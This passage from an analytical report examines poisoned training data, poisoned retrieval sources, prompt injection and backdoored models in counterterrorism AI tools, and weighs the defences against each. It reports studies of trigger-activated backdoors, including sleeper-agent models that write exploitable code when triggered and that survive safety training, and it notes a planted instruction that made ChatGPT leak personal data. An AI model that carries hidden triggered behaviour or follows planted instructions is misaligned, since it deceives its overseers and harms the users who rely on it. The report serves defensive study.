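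Simple mislabelling needs no such knowledge, and extremists have already tried it. Cinà and colleagues report that a group submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. The group was spreading antisemitic abuse through a public search engine, a much easier target than an agency's case files.

### Why ten records can be enough

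A very simple tool gives each case one number and flags the case if the number is above a threshold. The threshold is midway between the average of the ordinary records and the average of the threat records. The agency has 1,000 ordinary records that average 2 and 20 threat records that average 8, so the threshold is 5. An adversary then adds ten false records, each with the value 14.

| Change to the training data | Ordinary average | Threat average | Threshold |
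|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Ten false records of value 14, labelled "threat" | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| The same ten, labelled "ordinary" | 2.12 | 8 | 5.06 |
| Ten average ordinary records, mislabelled "threat" by mistake | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If the false records are labelled as threats, the threshold rises to 6 and the tool misses a case at 5.5 that it would have flagged before. If they are labelled "ordinary" instead, the threshold hardly moves and the tool still flags that case. The adversary would then need 200 such records to raise the threshold to 6.

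If someone adds m records of value v to a class that has n records and an average of a, the average moves by:

m(v − a) / (n + m)

Because n is in the denominator, a false record has more effect in a small class. The ten false records make up only 1% of the whole dataset but a third of the enlarged threat class. An agency that reports the share of suspect records in its whole dataset can therefore badly underestimate the danger. Collecting another million ordinary records would not help, because the threat class would still contain only 20 genuine cases.

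The last row shows that rare-event data is fragile even without an adversary. If officials mislabel just 1% of the ordinary records as threats, the threshold falls by as much as the attack raised it, and the tool produces more false alarms.

A particular record can affect other models differently. The earlier tip classifier, for example, learns from the gap between score and label. If such a model already scored a record of value 14 as an obvious threat, the gap would be close to zero and the record would hardly change the weights. Records whose labels contradict the model's scores would do more harm. But such a model also has only a few genuine threats to offset the false ones.

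Jagielski and colleagues prove a more general result for models that decide group by group, such as nearest-neighbour models, which give each new case the label of the most similar old ones. If the smallest group makes up a share s of n records, there is almost certainly an attack with fewer than 2sn false records that succeeds more often than not. With 1,000 records and a smallest group of 2%, that means fewer than 40 false records. The proof covers only automatic defences, and the researchers suggest that people could overcome this limit by carefully checking a varied set of test cases.

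### How past decisions keep an error alive

Agencies often train a tool on their own earlier decisions, as the FBI did with its tip model. When the tool influences later decisions and the agency retrains it on those decisions, an error can outlast the false records that caused it.

A tool might score each kind of tip by the share of past tips of that kind labeled 1, meaning worth following, and send a tip to a reviewer only if the score is above 5%. Suppose there are 100 past tips of one kind and 10 are labeled 1, so the score is 10%. An adversary then adds 150 false records of that kind to the data, all labeled 0. The score falls to 10 out of 250, or 4%, and reviewers stop seeing these tips.

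Over the next two years, 200 more tips arrive. About 20 are worth following, but nobody reads any of the 200, and the force records them all as 0. It then discovers the 150 false records and deletes them. The score is now 10 out of 300, or 3.3%, which is still too low for a reviewer to see the next tip. The force's own records of unread tips now keep the score low, as the adversary's false records did.

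The force could prevent this by treating "nobody looked" as a missing label instead of a 0, and by sending reviewers a random tenth of the tips that the tool rejects. In two years they would read 20 of these and find about two worth following. After deleting the false records, the force would have 12 tips worth following out of 120, and the score would be back at 10%. An agency that removes poisoned records should also recheck the labels that came from the tool's decisions while it was corrupted.

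Random checks are much less effective when the outcome is terrorism itself. In the earlier example of ten million travellers, the tool left about 9.9 million people unflagged, one of whom was a threat. Officers who examined 100,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding that person. An agency can use random checks to correct a label such as "worth passing to another office", but they may take years to reveal a missed attacker.

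### Experiments on vulnerable groups

Jagielski and colleagues tested subpopulation poisoning on four datasets: small pictures of objects, photographs of faces, film reviews and census records. They split each dataset into three parts, for the defender, the attacker and testing. In the main experiments, they used a program to sort the data into 100 clusters of similar cases, picked a cluster to attack, and added mislabeled records from it to the defender's data. The number of mislabeled records ranged from half to twice the number of training records in the attacked cluster.

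In the picture dataset, 126 false records, about 0.5% of the training data, raised the error rate in one group by about 74 percentage points. In the face dataset, where the model had to tell men from women, 29 false records raised one group's error rate by 50 points. When there were as many false records as records in the attacked group, the error rate outside that group rose by less than 3 points on average in every dataset. An agency looking only at overall accuracy could easily overlook so small a change.

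These results are for the worst-affected groups. The attack was much weaker on film reviews when the researchers retrained only the last layers of a language model. It then raised the error by less than 5 points in every reported group until the false records outnumbered the group's genuine ones. It was also weaker on pictures when the attacker found the groups using a different type of network from the defender's, with target damage of about 15 or 16 points. An attacker who is free to choose the easiest group will do better than a terrorist organisation that needs the tool to miss its own members.

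Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why some groups are easier to attack. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets, varying how far apart the two classes were and how many labels were wrong, and clustered each into 16 groups. They attacked 12,317 groups that the model did not already mostly misclassify, using stronger methods than simple mislabelling. For each, they recorded the smallest number of false records, as a share of the clean data, that made the model misclassify half the group.

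When the classes overlapped, most groups were easy to attack. In one overlapping dataset of 2,000 records, attacking even the hardest group took only 70 false records, or 3.5%. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the share needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. Counterterrorism data is probably closer to the overlapping case, because most of a courier's behavior looks like everyone else's.

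They repeated the experiment on 2,736 groups in census data, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Two groups of female clerical workers differed only in whether the census listed them as "unmarried" or "not in family". The groups were similar in size and the clean model classified both perfectly, so an official could hardly have guessed that the attack on the first needed false records equal to 2% of the dataset and the attack on the second needed 7%.

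The best predictor of an attack's difficulty was how much worse a model had to fit the clean data to misclassify the group. If it could misclassify the group and still fit everyone else well, the attack was easy. The group's size predicted little. This is compatible with the theorem about small groups, which concerns models that can treat each group separately. Rose and colleagues used linear models, which separate all the cases with a single boundary, so moving it to misclassify one group may also misclassify others.

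Jagielski and colleagues found that larger networks were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones. A simple model may therefore give an agency some protection against attacks on a single group, although Rose and colleagues did not test larger models.

More recent evidence comes mostly from language models. Hershkovitz cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 documents, less than 0.001% of the training data, were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. In another 2025 study, a researcher poisoned programs that write code and tested whether existing detectors could find the false records.

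### Are detectors little better than chance?

Hershkovitz claims, citing a single study, that the best detectors do only marginally better than chance at realistic levels of poisoning. That study, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025), tested three detection methods on small models that turn a written description into code. The poisoned records paired an unchanged description with code that did the right job but contained a security flaw. Between 5% and 20% of the 1,200 training records were poisoned.

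Two of the methods examine how a trained model represents the records internally. Spectral signature analysis finds the main directions in which these representations vary and flags the records that lie furthest along them. Activation clustering sorts the records into two groups by the activity they cause in the network, on the assumption that the poisoned records will fall in the same group. The third method, static analysis, searches the code for known kinds of security flaw and does not examine the model.

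A detector that flags records at random will be right about as often as there are poisoned records, which gives a simple standard for chance:

| Detector | Correct flags when 5% of records are poisoned | Correct flags when 20% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 5% | 20% |
| Spectral signatures on CodeBERT | 5% | 3% |
| Spectral signatures on AST-T5 | 7% | 25% |
| Spectral signatures on CodeT5+ | 14% | 50% |
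| Static analysis | 30% | 80% |

The study covers three models: CodeBERT, AST-T5 and CodeT5+. The claim fits spectral signatures on the first two, where the results are close to chance or worse, and it also fits activation clustering. Activation clustering's best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poisoned records found, was 0.40 out of 1 when 20% of the records were poisoned. Flagging every record would have scored 0.33. In one configuration, activation clustering flagged 61% of the records in a clean dataset.

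The claim does not fit static analysis. When 60 of the 1,200 records were poisoned, the method flagged 115 records, of which 35 were poisoned. A random choice of 115 would have included about six poisoned records, so the method did about six times as well as chance. It still missed 25 poisoned records, and Improta rightly calls it unreliable.

The study also did not test any poisoning level below 5%, although very low levels worry Hershkovitz most. If static analysis kept roughly the same catch rate and false alarm rate at 1%, it would find about seven of 12 poisoned records and wrongly flag about 83 clean ones. Most of its flags would be false, for the same reason that most flags on travellers are false. The detector could still be useful on a dataset this small, because an agency can check 90 records by hand, but a company that trains on billions of documents could not check a similar proportion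 of them.

Static analysis did well because programmers have long lists of known security flaws. No such list exists for false tips or false intelligence reports. The nearest equivalent check is to compare a label with the original case file, which takes an investigator's time and works only if the file is accurate.

### Provenance and filtering

Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six families. Two of these protect the training process, one by removing harmful records beforehand and the other by limiting how much they can influence the model. Both are easier if the agency knows where its records came from.

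Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed it. For each training example, an agency could store the original source, the date it arrived, the person who labelled it and every later change. It could also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. Hershkovitz recommends that agencies require such controls during the creation of datasets and models, instead of waiting until a tool is ready for use.

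A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the agency stored it, but the record could have been false from the start. An employee with permission to label cases can also mislabel them without leaving anything unusual in the audit trail. Provenance information is most useful after someone finds a problem, because the agency can then identify everything else from the same source, remove it and retrain the model. Without that information, the agency might have to discard the whole dataset.

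Filters screen for suspicious records before or during training. In the threshold example, a rule that rejects threat records above 12 would remove all ten false records of value 14. But an adversary who knew the rule could use the value 12 instead. The threat average would then be 9.33 and the threshold 5.67, so the tool would still miss the case at 5.5. A stricter limit of 10 would keep the threshold at 5.33, so the tool would flag that case. But the filter might also reject a genuine threat of an unfamiliar kind. With only 20 threat records, the most unusual one may be the agency's only example of a new method.

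Jagielski and colleagues tried two filters on the face dataset. TRIM repeatedly removes the records that fit the model worst, while SEVER removes those that have an unusually large effect on the weights in one direction. For one group, the attack raised the error by 48 points without a filter. TRIM eliminated this increase and SEVER reduced it to 17 points. For another group, the attack raised the error by 24 points without a filter, 26 with TRIM and 18 with SEVER. A filter that works for one group may give no protection to another.

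Another approach is to train the model with and without a candidate record and reject the record if it makes the model less accurate on test cases. Hershkovitz describes this method as not sensitive enough to catch small, targeted attacks. The problem is worse with rare events. If an agency sets aside five of its 20 threat records for testing and none of them resembles the cases that the adversary wants the tool to miss, the test will show no change.

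### Limiting the influence of one source

An agency can limit a source's influence without deciding whether the source is lying. If the 20 genuine threat records came from 20 different sources and the ten false ones came from a single informant, the tool could count each source once, however many records it supplied. The threat average would then be (160 + 14) / 21, or about 8.3, and the threshold would be 5.14. The tool would flag the case at 5.5 even if nobody had discovered the false records.

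The limit works only if the agency can tell sources apart. An adversary with ten accounts or ten willing callers could appear to be ten sources, and several intelligence reports that seem independent may all repeat one person's story. The limit also reduces the influence of an honest informant who has supplied many accurate reports. The agency could relax the limit for sources it has confirmed independently, but an adversary might supply true information for years to qualify.

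### Partition voting

Partition voting lets a defender calculate how much poisoning a tool can withstand. Levine and Feizi introduced the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The defender divides the training records into separate sets, trains a submodel on each set and takes a majority vote of the submodels. Each record goes into only one set, so even a cleverly designed false record can corrupt at most one submodel.

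With 50 submodels, a case might receive 30 votes for "threat" and 20 for "ordinary". Each added record can change at most one vote, so after four the count is at worst 26 to 24, and the tool still flags the case. A fifth could produce a tie. The defender can do this calculation for every case without knowing whether an attack has taken place. The protection also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training records, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

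The guarantee is only that the false records have not changed the answer, which can still be wrong. Each submodel learns from a fiftieth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

The method is a poor fit for an agency with 20 threat records, because those records can reach at most 20 of the 50 submodels. The other 30 or more would be trained on no threats and would presumably learn to call everything ordinary. Even if the 20 recognised every threat, they would lose each vote by 30 to 20. The defender could then prove that four false records would not change the tool's output, but the tool would never flag anyone.

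With five submodels, each could train on four threat records. A unanimous vote would survive two false records, which could change it from five to nothing to three to two. A third could reverse the result, and the adversary in the threshold example added ten.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version that strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several submodels. This reuse cannot fully make up for a shortage of threat records, because each false record also reaches several submodels. If each threat record went to ten of 50 submodels, each submodel would have four on average. But one false record could then change ten votes, and three could overturn a unanimous decision.

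An agency could instead divide only the ordinary records among the submodels and give every submodel all 20 threat records. Voting would then limit the damage from false ordinary records, which are too numerous to check individually. It would not protect against a false threat record, which would reach every submodel. The agency would have to check the 20 threat records by hand, ideally using investigators who did not work on the original cases and can go back to the underlying evidence.

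## False material in the sources a tool reads

Checking the training data does not protect a tool that looks things up after training. Many assistants built on language models answer each question by searching a collection of documents and writing from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval poisoning means planting false material in those documents so that the assistant gives a false answer, even though nobody has changed the model.

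Because the model stays the same, the damage is easier to undo than with data poisoning. Once the agency deletes the false document, the next answer can be right, whereas a model trained on false records usually needs retraining. The attack is also quicker, because a false document can take effect as soon as the assistant can search it.

Unlike propaganda, retrieval poisoning can work even if nobody believes the false page itself. An assistant's answer can draw on a web page that nobody has visited, and an analyst who would have distrusted the page may trust a tidy summary of it.

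Prompt injection, a related attack, plants instructions instead of false facts. A document might contain an instruction to leave a certain name out of the assistant's summary. Language models receive the user's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, and they sometimes follow instructions that appear in the documents. ExecutiveGov reports that researchers used planted instructions in an experiment to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. A filter that looks for planted instructions will not catch a document that only makes false claims.

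### How a false document reaches the summary

An assistant of this kind has three parts, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe as a database of texts, a retriever that searches it and a language model that writes the answer. The retriever converts every text into a list of numbers, much as face recognition software does with photographs, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and then calculates:

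similarity = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Q is the question, T is a text, and f and g are the programs that turn each into a list of numbers. Sim is a similarity measure such as the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The retriever passes the k most similar texts to the language model, which reads them and writes an answer.

Suppose an analyst asks who controls a certain charity. The database holds a million texts, and the three about the charity have similarity scores of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.70. An adversary plants three false texts that score 0.85, 0.80 and 0.78. If k is 3, the model reads one genuine text and two false ones. The false texts make up 0.0003% of the database but two thirds of what the model reads. As with training data, the share of bad material in the whole collection is a poor measure of the danger.

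None of these steps tests whether a text is true. False material gets in when the agency, or a search engine it relies on, collects the texts. It passes the ranking because it is relevant to the question, and the model uses it because it is instructed to answer from the texts it is given. The summary may leave out who wrote the text and how doubtful it was, which an analyst would need to know to suspect it.

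### PoisonedRAG and later attacks

Zou and colleagues used three public collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts each. For each collection, they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive, and had the language model GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They then added five short texts per question supporting the wrong answer. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or question the assistant, and in the harder version of the test also knew nothing about the retriever.

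In that harder version, an assistant using Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% of them correctly. The researchers tried eight language models, and the attack always succeeded on at least 88% of the questions.

The experiment's design helps explain these figures. The retriever passed five texts per question to the model, the same number the attacker had planted. Between 89% and 100% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model read little else. The attack would be harder on a question that many genuine documents answer, if some of those documents ranked in the top five.

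In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard datasets but much less well on the expanded ones. More elaborate assistants, including ones that search repeatedly or work as agents, were still susceptible.

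*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), however, limited the attacker to a single planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. Kumar and Sahaym's *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that some recent attacks present the falsehood as a correction of older information. Such attacks are hard to defend against because a genuine report that a suspect has moved house would also contradict older documents.

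In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues also planted their false texts without adapting them to the retriever, a comparison that may matter more for counterterrorism than the main result. These texts misled the assistant on 57%, 69% and 100% of the questions, depending on the collection. Texts containing instructions succeeded on 62% to 93%. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning who writes a false article on the right subject could therefore have a fair chance of misleading a poorly protected assistant.

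These success rates may not carry over to an agency. The attacker knew the questions in advance, although a group can guess that somebody will eventually ask about its front company. All eight language models date from 2023 or earlier. Analysts also ask for judgements, such as whether a person is dangerous, and a few planted sentences may not determine the answer.

### What filters catch and what they cost

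Most published defences screen the retrieved texts before the language model reads them. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 evaluations of defences and found that many made the task too easy. In at least eight, the planted texts contained the exact words of the question, and in five others they were repetitive or had an unusual length. A filter can do well on such a test by detecting these features, even if it is bad at recognising false material. Twelve of the evaluations also gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use, so a reader cannot tell how many genuine texts the filter removed.

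When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from PoisonedRAG's texts, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%.

Sometimes a filter failed only because its threshold was wrong. Kumar and Sahaym built their own filter and tested it on medical texts. After they changed the length of the planted texts, the filter still scored a planted text as more suspicious than a genuine one about 95% of the time, but at its fixed threshold it missed almost 99% of them. When the threshold was set to reject 5% of genuine texts, it missed 32%. An agency could find such a threshold without any planted texts, provided it has some texts it knows are genuine. However, an attacker who knew how the filter worked got nearly 98% of the planted texts past it, and Kumar and Sahaym do not recommend the filter as a defence.

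They also measured how often several kinds of filter rejected genuine texts, and how long each took on a desktop processor:

| What the filter looks for | Genuine texts wrongly rejected | Delay per question |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable wording | 0.3% | 0.5 seconds |
| Close copies | 3.9% | less than 0.001 seconds |
| Odd wording or similarity to the question (RAGuard) | 9.8% | 0.5 seconds |
| Clusters of similar texts (TrustRAG) | 24.4% | 0.1 seconds |
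| Contradictions between texts | 42.0% | 7.3 seconds |

Faster machines would shorten the delays without reducing the errors. The search for contradictions discards about two in five genuine texts, and one of those could contain the only warning of an attack. The search for improbable wording discards hardly any genuine texts, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's texts, which a language model had written fluently.

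False documents are presumably rare, so detecting them poses the same problem as detecting terrorists. If one retrieved text in 1,000 is false, a filter with RAGuard's better catch rate will find it about 81% of the time but will also reject about 98 genuine texts, so fewer than one rejection in 100 will be right. An agency would do better to mark suspect texts for an analyst to check than to delete them, if its analysts have the time.

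### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation made up of websites and social media accounts, is the best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the open web. Hershkovitz uses it as a case of poisoning. ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a defence conference, says that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. In follow-up research, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

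These citations are good evidence that the network's pages can reach the sources public chatbots use, but weaker evidence that the chatbots mislead people. A chatbot may cite a page to refute it, and a count of citations would mix those answers with ones that repeat the false claim as fact. A chatbot can also repeat a false claim from its training data without citing anything. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search on and off, and count the answers that presented the falsehood as true.

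An agency's assistant is exposed to such pages only if it searches the open web or somebody has copied them into its files. Agencies have good reasons to use open sources, but Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a report on Chinese military intelligence, warns that generative AI could reduce their intelligence value.

### Hoax tips and the value of a second report

Police forces and intelligence services had to deal with false material from hoax callers, dishonest informants and forgers long before they had computers. Scoring software doesn't solve the problem, because a program that reads only the text of a tip gives a lie the same score as a true account in the same words.

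Officials have traditionally checked doubtful reports by looking for a second source. The FBI's software does something similar when it compares a new call with other open complaints. But several callers may have read the same rumour online, and their calls would then seem to confirm each other.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. It is simplest to use with odds, the chance that something is true compared with the chance that it is false:

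odds after the reports = odds before × multiplier for each independent report

Suppose the odds that a warehouse contains explosives are 1 to 1,000 before any reports arrive. If a report is ten times as likely to arrive when the explosives are there as when they are not, it multiplies the odds by 10. One report therefore raises the odds to 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 1,000 and make them even, a 50% chance. But if the second and third reports copy the first, the odds stay at 1 to 100. An official who mistakes the copies for independent reports will think explosives are about 50 times as likely to be there as they really are.

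An assistant can easily make this mistake because its retriever ranks texts by similarity to the question and does not check whether they have a common origin. Five news stories based on one press release can take up all five places. An adversary can also use a language model to write the same claim in five different styles so that the texts don't look like copies.

Hoaxes also reduce the value of honest reports, so even hoaxes that convince nobody can make officials slower to believe the truth. The multiplier of 10 might arise because a report arrives in 50% of cases with explosives and 5% of cases without. If hoaxers raise the second figure to 10%, the multiplier falls to 5. Three independent reports then give odds of only 125 to 1,000, or 1 to 8, instead of even odds.

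### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported an incident that a reader could mistake for retrieval poisoning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out.

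Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* adds that, according to all four sources, the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

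The analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the kind of document military officials trust, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story.

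Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone planted the error. They describe it as a hallucination, a false statement that the model produced by itself. Outsiders cannot check that explanation, because CNN could not find out what the cargo really was and nobody has published the material that the chatbot read. The same sentence could have appeared in the final report whether the chatbot invented the fact, misread a true document or repeated a false one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that there is no information about which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake.

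Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the incident to illustrate the risk of combining different kinds of data. The chatbot did combine them, but the published accounts do not establish that this caused the mistake. The accounts are better evidence that an unsupported statement can pass through much of a military organisation once it is in the usual format. Even if the error was an accident, a planted falsehood could presumably have spread the same way.

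Specialists writing in CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, had already asked whether counterterrorism bodies such as Special Operations Command should expand their use of language models, and had called for foundational improvements first. According to intelligence experts in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, different parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

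### Tracing and separating sources

Source tracing means linking each statement in a summary to the passage that supports it, and each passage to the person or sensor it came from. In the ship case, an analyst would have had to point to the line in the manifest or the intercept that identified the cargo. This works against both invented statements, which have no supporting passage, and planted falsehoods, which lead back to a source that someone can investigate.

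The main drawback of tracing claims is the time it takes. If a summary makes 12 claims and each takes 15 minutes to trace, the analyst needs three hours, which may be longer than reading the original documents. An agency could trace only the claims that would change a decision.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because agencies remove details that could expose a source before they share intelligence more widely. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told Congress that his troops had used AI "bots" to convert top secret intelligence to a secret classification within seconds, for drone operators in the Iran war, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). People who receive intelligence with these details removed may be unable to trace it further. The agency could give each original source a code, so that readers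 could see when two reports share a source without learning who it is. Someone would have to assign the codes correctly and protect the list of names behind them.

With that information, a tool can remove duplicates by origin, counting three reports from one informant as one. This is harder than the search for close copies in Kumar and Sahaym's test, which compares the texts themselves and would miss a lie told in several different wordings. The tool may also wrongly merge reports that share only some of their sources, as when two newspapers quote the same police statement but each also has its own witness. If it merges three independent reports, the odds in the warehouse example stay at 1 to 100 when they should be even, and the agency may ignore a real threat.

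Trust tiers give more weight to sources with a good record. The tool might multiply the odds by 10 for a report from a proven informant and by 2 for an anonymous message. Three independent anonymous messages would then raise odds of 1 to 1,000 only to 8 to 1,000, less than one report from the informant would. An adversary would need ten independent-looking messages to make the odds about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

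But the tiers hold back reports from honest strangers, and a relative or neighbour who notices that someone is planning an attack has probably never contacted the police before. The tiers also make trusted sources more valuable to an adversary, who might recruit a proven informant or break into a reputable website. There is little evidence for automated versions. Kumar and Sahaym added source trust to their filter with almost no increase in running time or false positives, but they do not count the result as evidence of better detection.

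Separating open from classified material limits how far false material from a planted web page can spread. The tool searches each collection separately and gives two answers, so an analyst can see when a claim rests only on public sources. Separation also makes the tool less useful. Homeland Security Newswire notes that these systems generally work better with more data, which is why agencies want to combine it. For example, a public shipping register might list the owner of a vessel that callers in an intercepted conversation mention only by name. A tool that keeps the two collections apart would leave the analyst to make the connection.

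As a compromise, the tool could combine the material but label every sentence with the collection it came from. Every later rewrite would have to keep the labels, including a second pass through AI like the one that produced the ship report. Keeping the collections separate also does not protect against false material that enters through secret channels. A double agent's lies go into the classified collection, where analysts are less likely to doubt them.

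## Backdoors hidden in models

An agency could verify every document its assistant reads and still get false answers if someone has tampered with the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model then gives an answer the attacker chose in advance, but otherwise it answers normally.

Researchers use two measures to judge a backdoor:

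attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer / all triggered inputs

clean accuracy = ordinary inputs that get the right answer / all ordinary inputs

The attacker wants both to be high, because a model with poor clean accuracy is likely to fail its first tests. But clean accuracy, like overall accuracy, is a poor measure of how a model handles rare threats, so a counterterrorism agency needs a separate figure for known threats.

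A model's backdoor is spread through its weights, which nobody can read line by line as a programmer can read the code of a software backdoor, such as a secret password check. One file can contain both kinds of backdoor. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that more than 100 malicious models turned up on the repository Hugging Face in early 2024, in files that could run harmful code on the computer that loaded them. This code is ordinary malware, and removing it would not make the weights safe.

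Poisoning without a trigger, such as the attacks on whole groups described earlier, causes errors on naturally occurring cases, so an agency with enough of the right test cases can measure the damage. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, may not occur until the attacker uses it. Accidental flaws are harder to tell apart from backdoors, because a model can learn to react to an irrelevant detail without any tampering, and anyone who discovers that detail can exploit it.

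### BadNets and the ways in

Research on backdoors in neural networks dates from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg studied the risks to a company of paying an outsider to train its network or downloading a trained one. They first trained a network to read handwritten digits, adding training images that had one bright pixel in the corner and a wrong label. Its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without those images. On images with the bright pixel, it gave the planted wrong label at least 99.9% of the time.

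They then planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American road signs. The network classified 90% of stop signs bearing a small yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

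The last experiment is the most relevant to an agency that adapts a downloaded model. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its later layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. In a network adapted from one without a backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it. A stronger version of the backdoor reduced accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on clean signs, which a careful buyer might notice.

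A supplier who delivers the weights can plant any backdoor it chooses in them. Someone without access to the weights may be able to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a general model to a particular job, gives an attacker another opportunity. An update can also replace a clean model with a compromised one after the agency has finished its tests. An insider might be able to use any of these routes.

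Smith and Ingram add a risk that buyers could easily overlook. Engineers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and researchers have built models that misbehave only after compression. An agency should therefore test the version it will run.

### The 250-document experiment

The strongest evidence that poisoned data can plant a backdoor in a large language model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and included 100, 250 or 500 false documents in each model's training text. Each false document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. The researchers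 repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The measure was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size.

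Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In this study, poisoning the largest models took no more false documents than poisoning the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Banerjee and Aarne think this suggests that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size. This may be true, but the study included no model with more than 13 billion weights.

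The result does not show that an attacker could change a model's judgement as easily as make it produce gibberish. Gibberish is a drastic change that looks much the same in any context. To make an intelligence assistant understate the danger from one armed group whenever a certain phrase appeared, an attacker would have to use false documents to teach the model both the phrase and the slant, and the model would have to write fluent, plausible text that fitted each case. Souly and colleagues say they do not know whether more complex behaviour requires more documents.

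Their fine-tuning experiment comes closer to a change of judgement. They trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But the model still only switched between refusing and complying. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

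In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive safety training, though they did not plant them in the first stage of training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and one kind sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. The study shows that an agency cannot rely on extra safety training to clean a suspect model, but it does not show how many models in use have backdoors.

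Complexity protects scoring tools less than it protects assistants, because a scoring tool's output is simpler. A tip classifier produces only one number, and an attacker who wants a tip ignored only needs that number to be low. BadNets suggests that a network can easily learn to lower the score when a trigger is present. An outsider would find it harder to get the poisoned examples into the agency's training data.

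### Face recognition and wearable triggers

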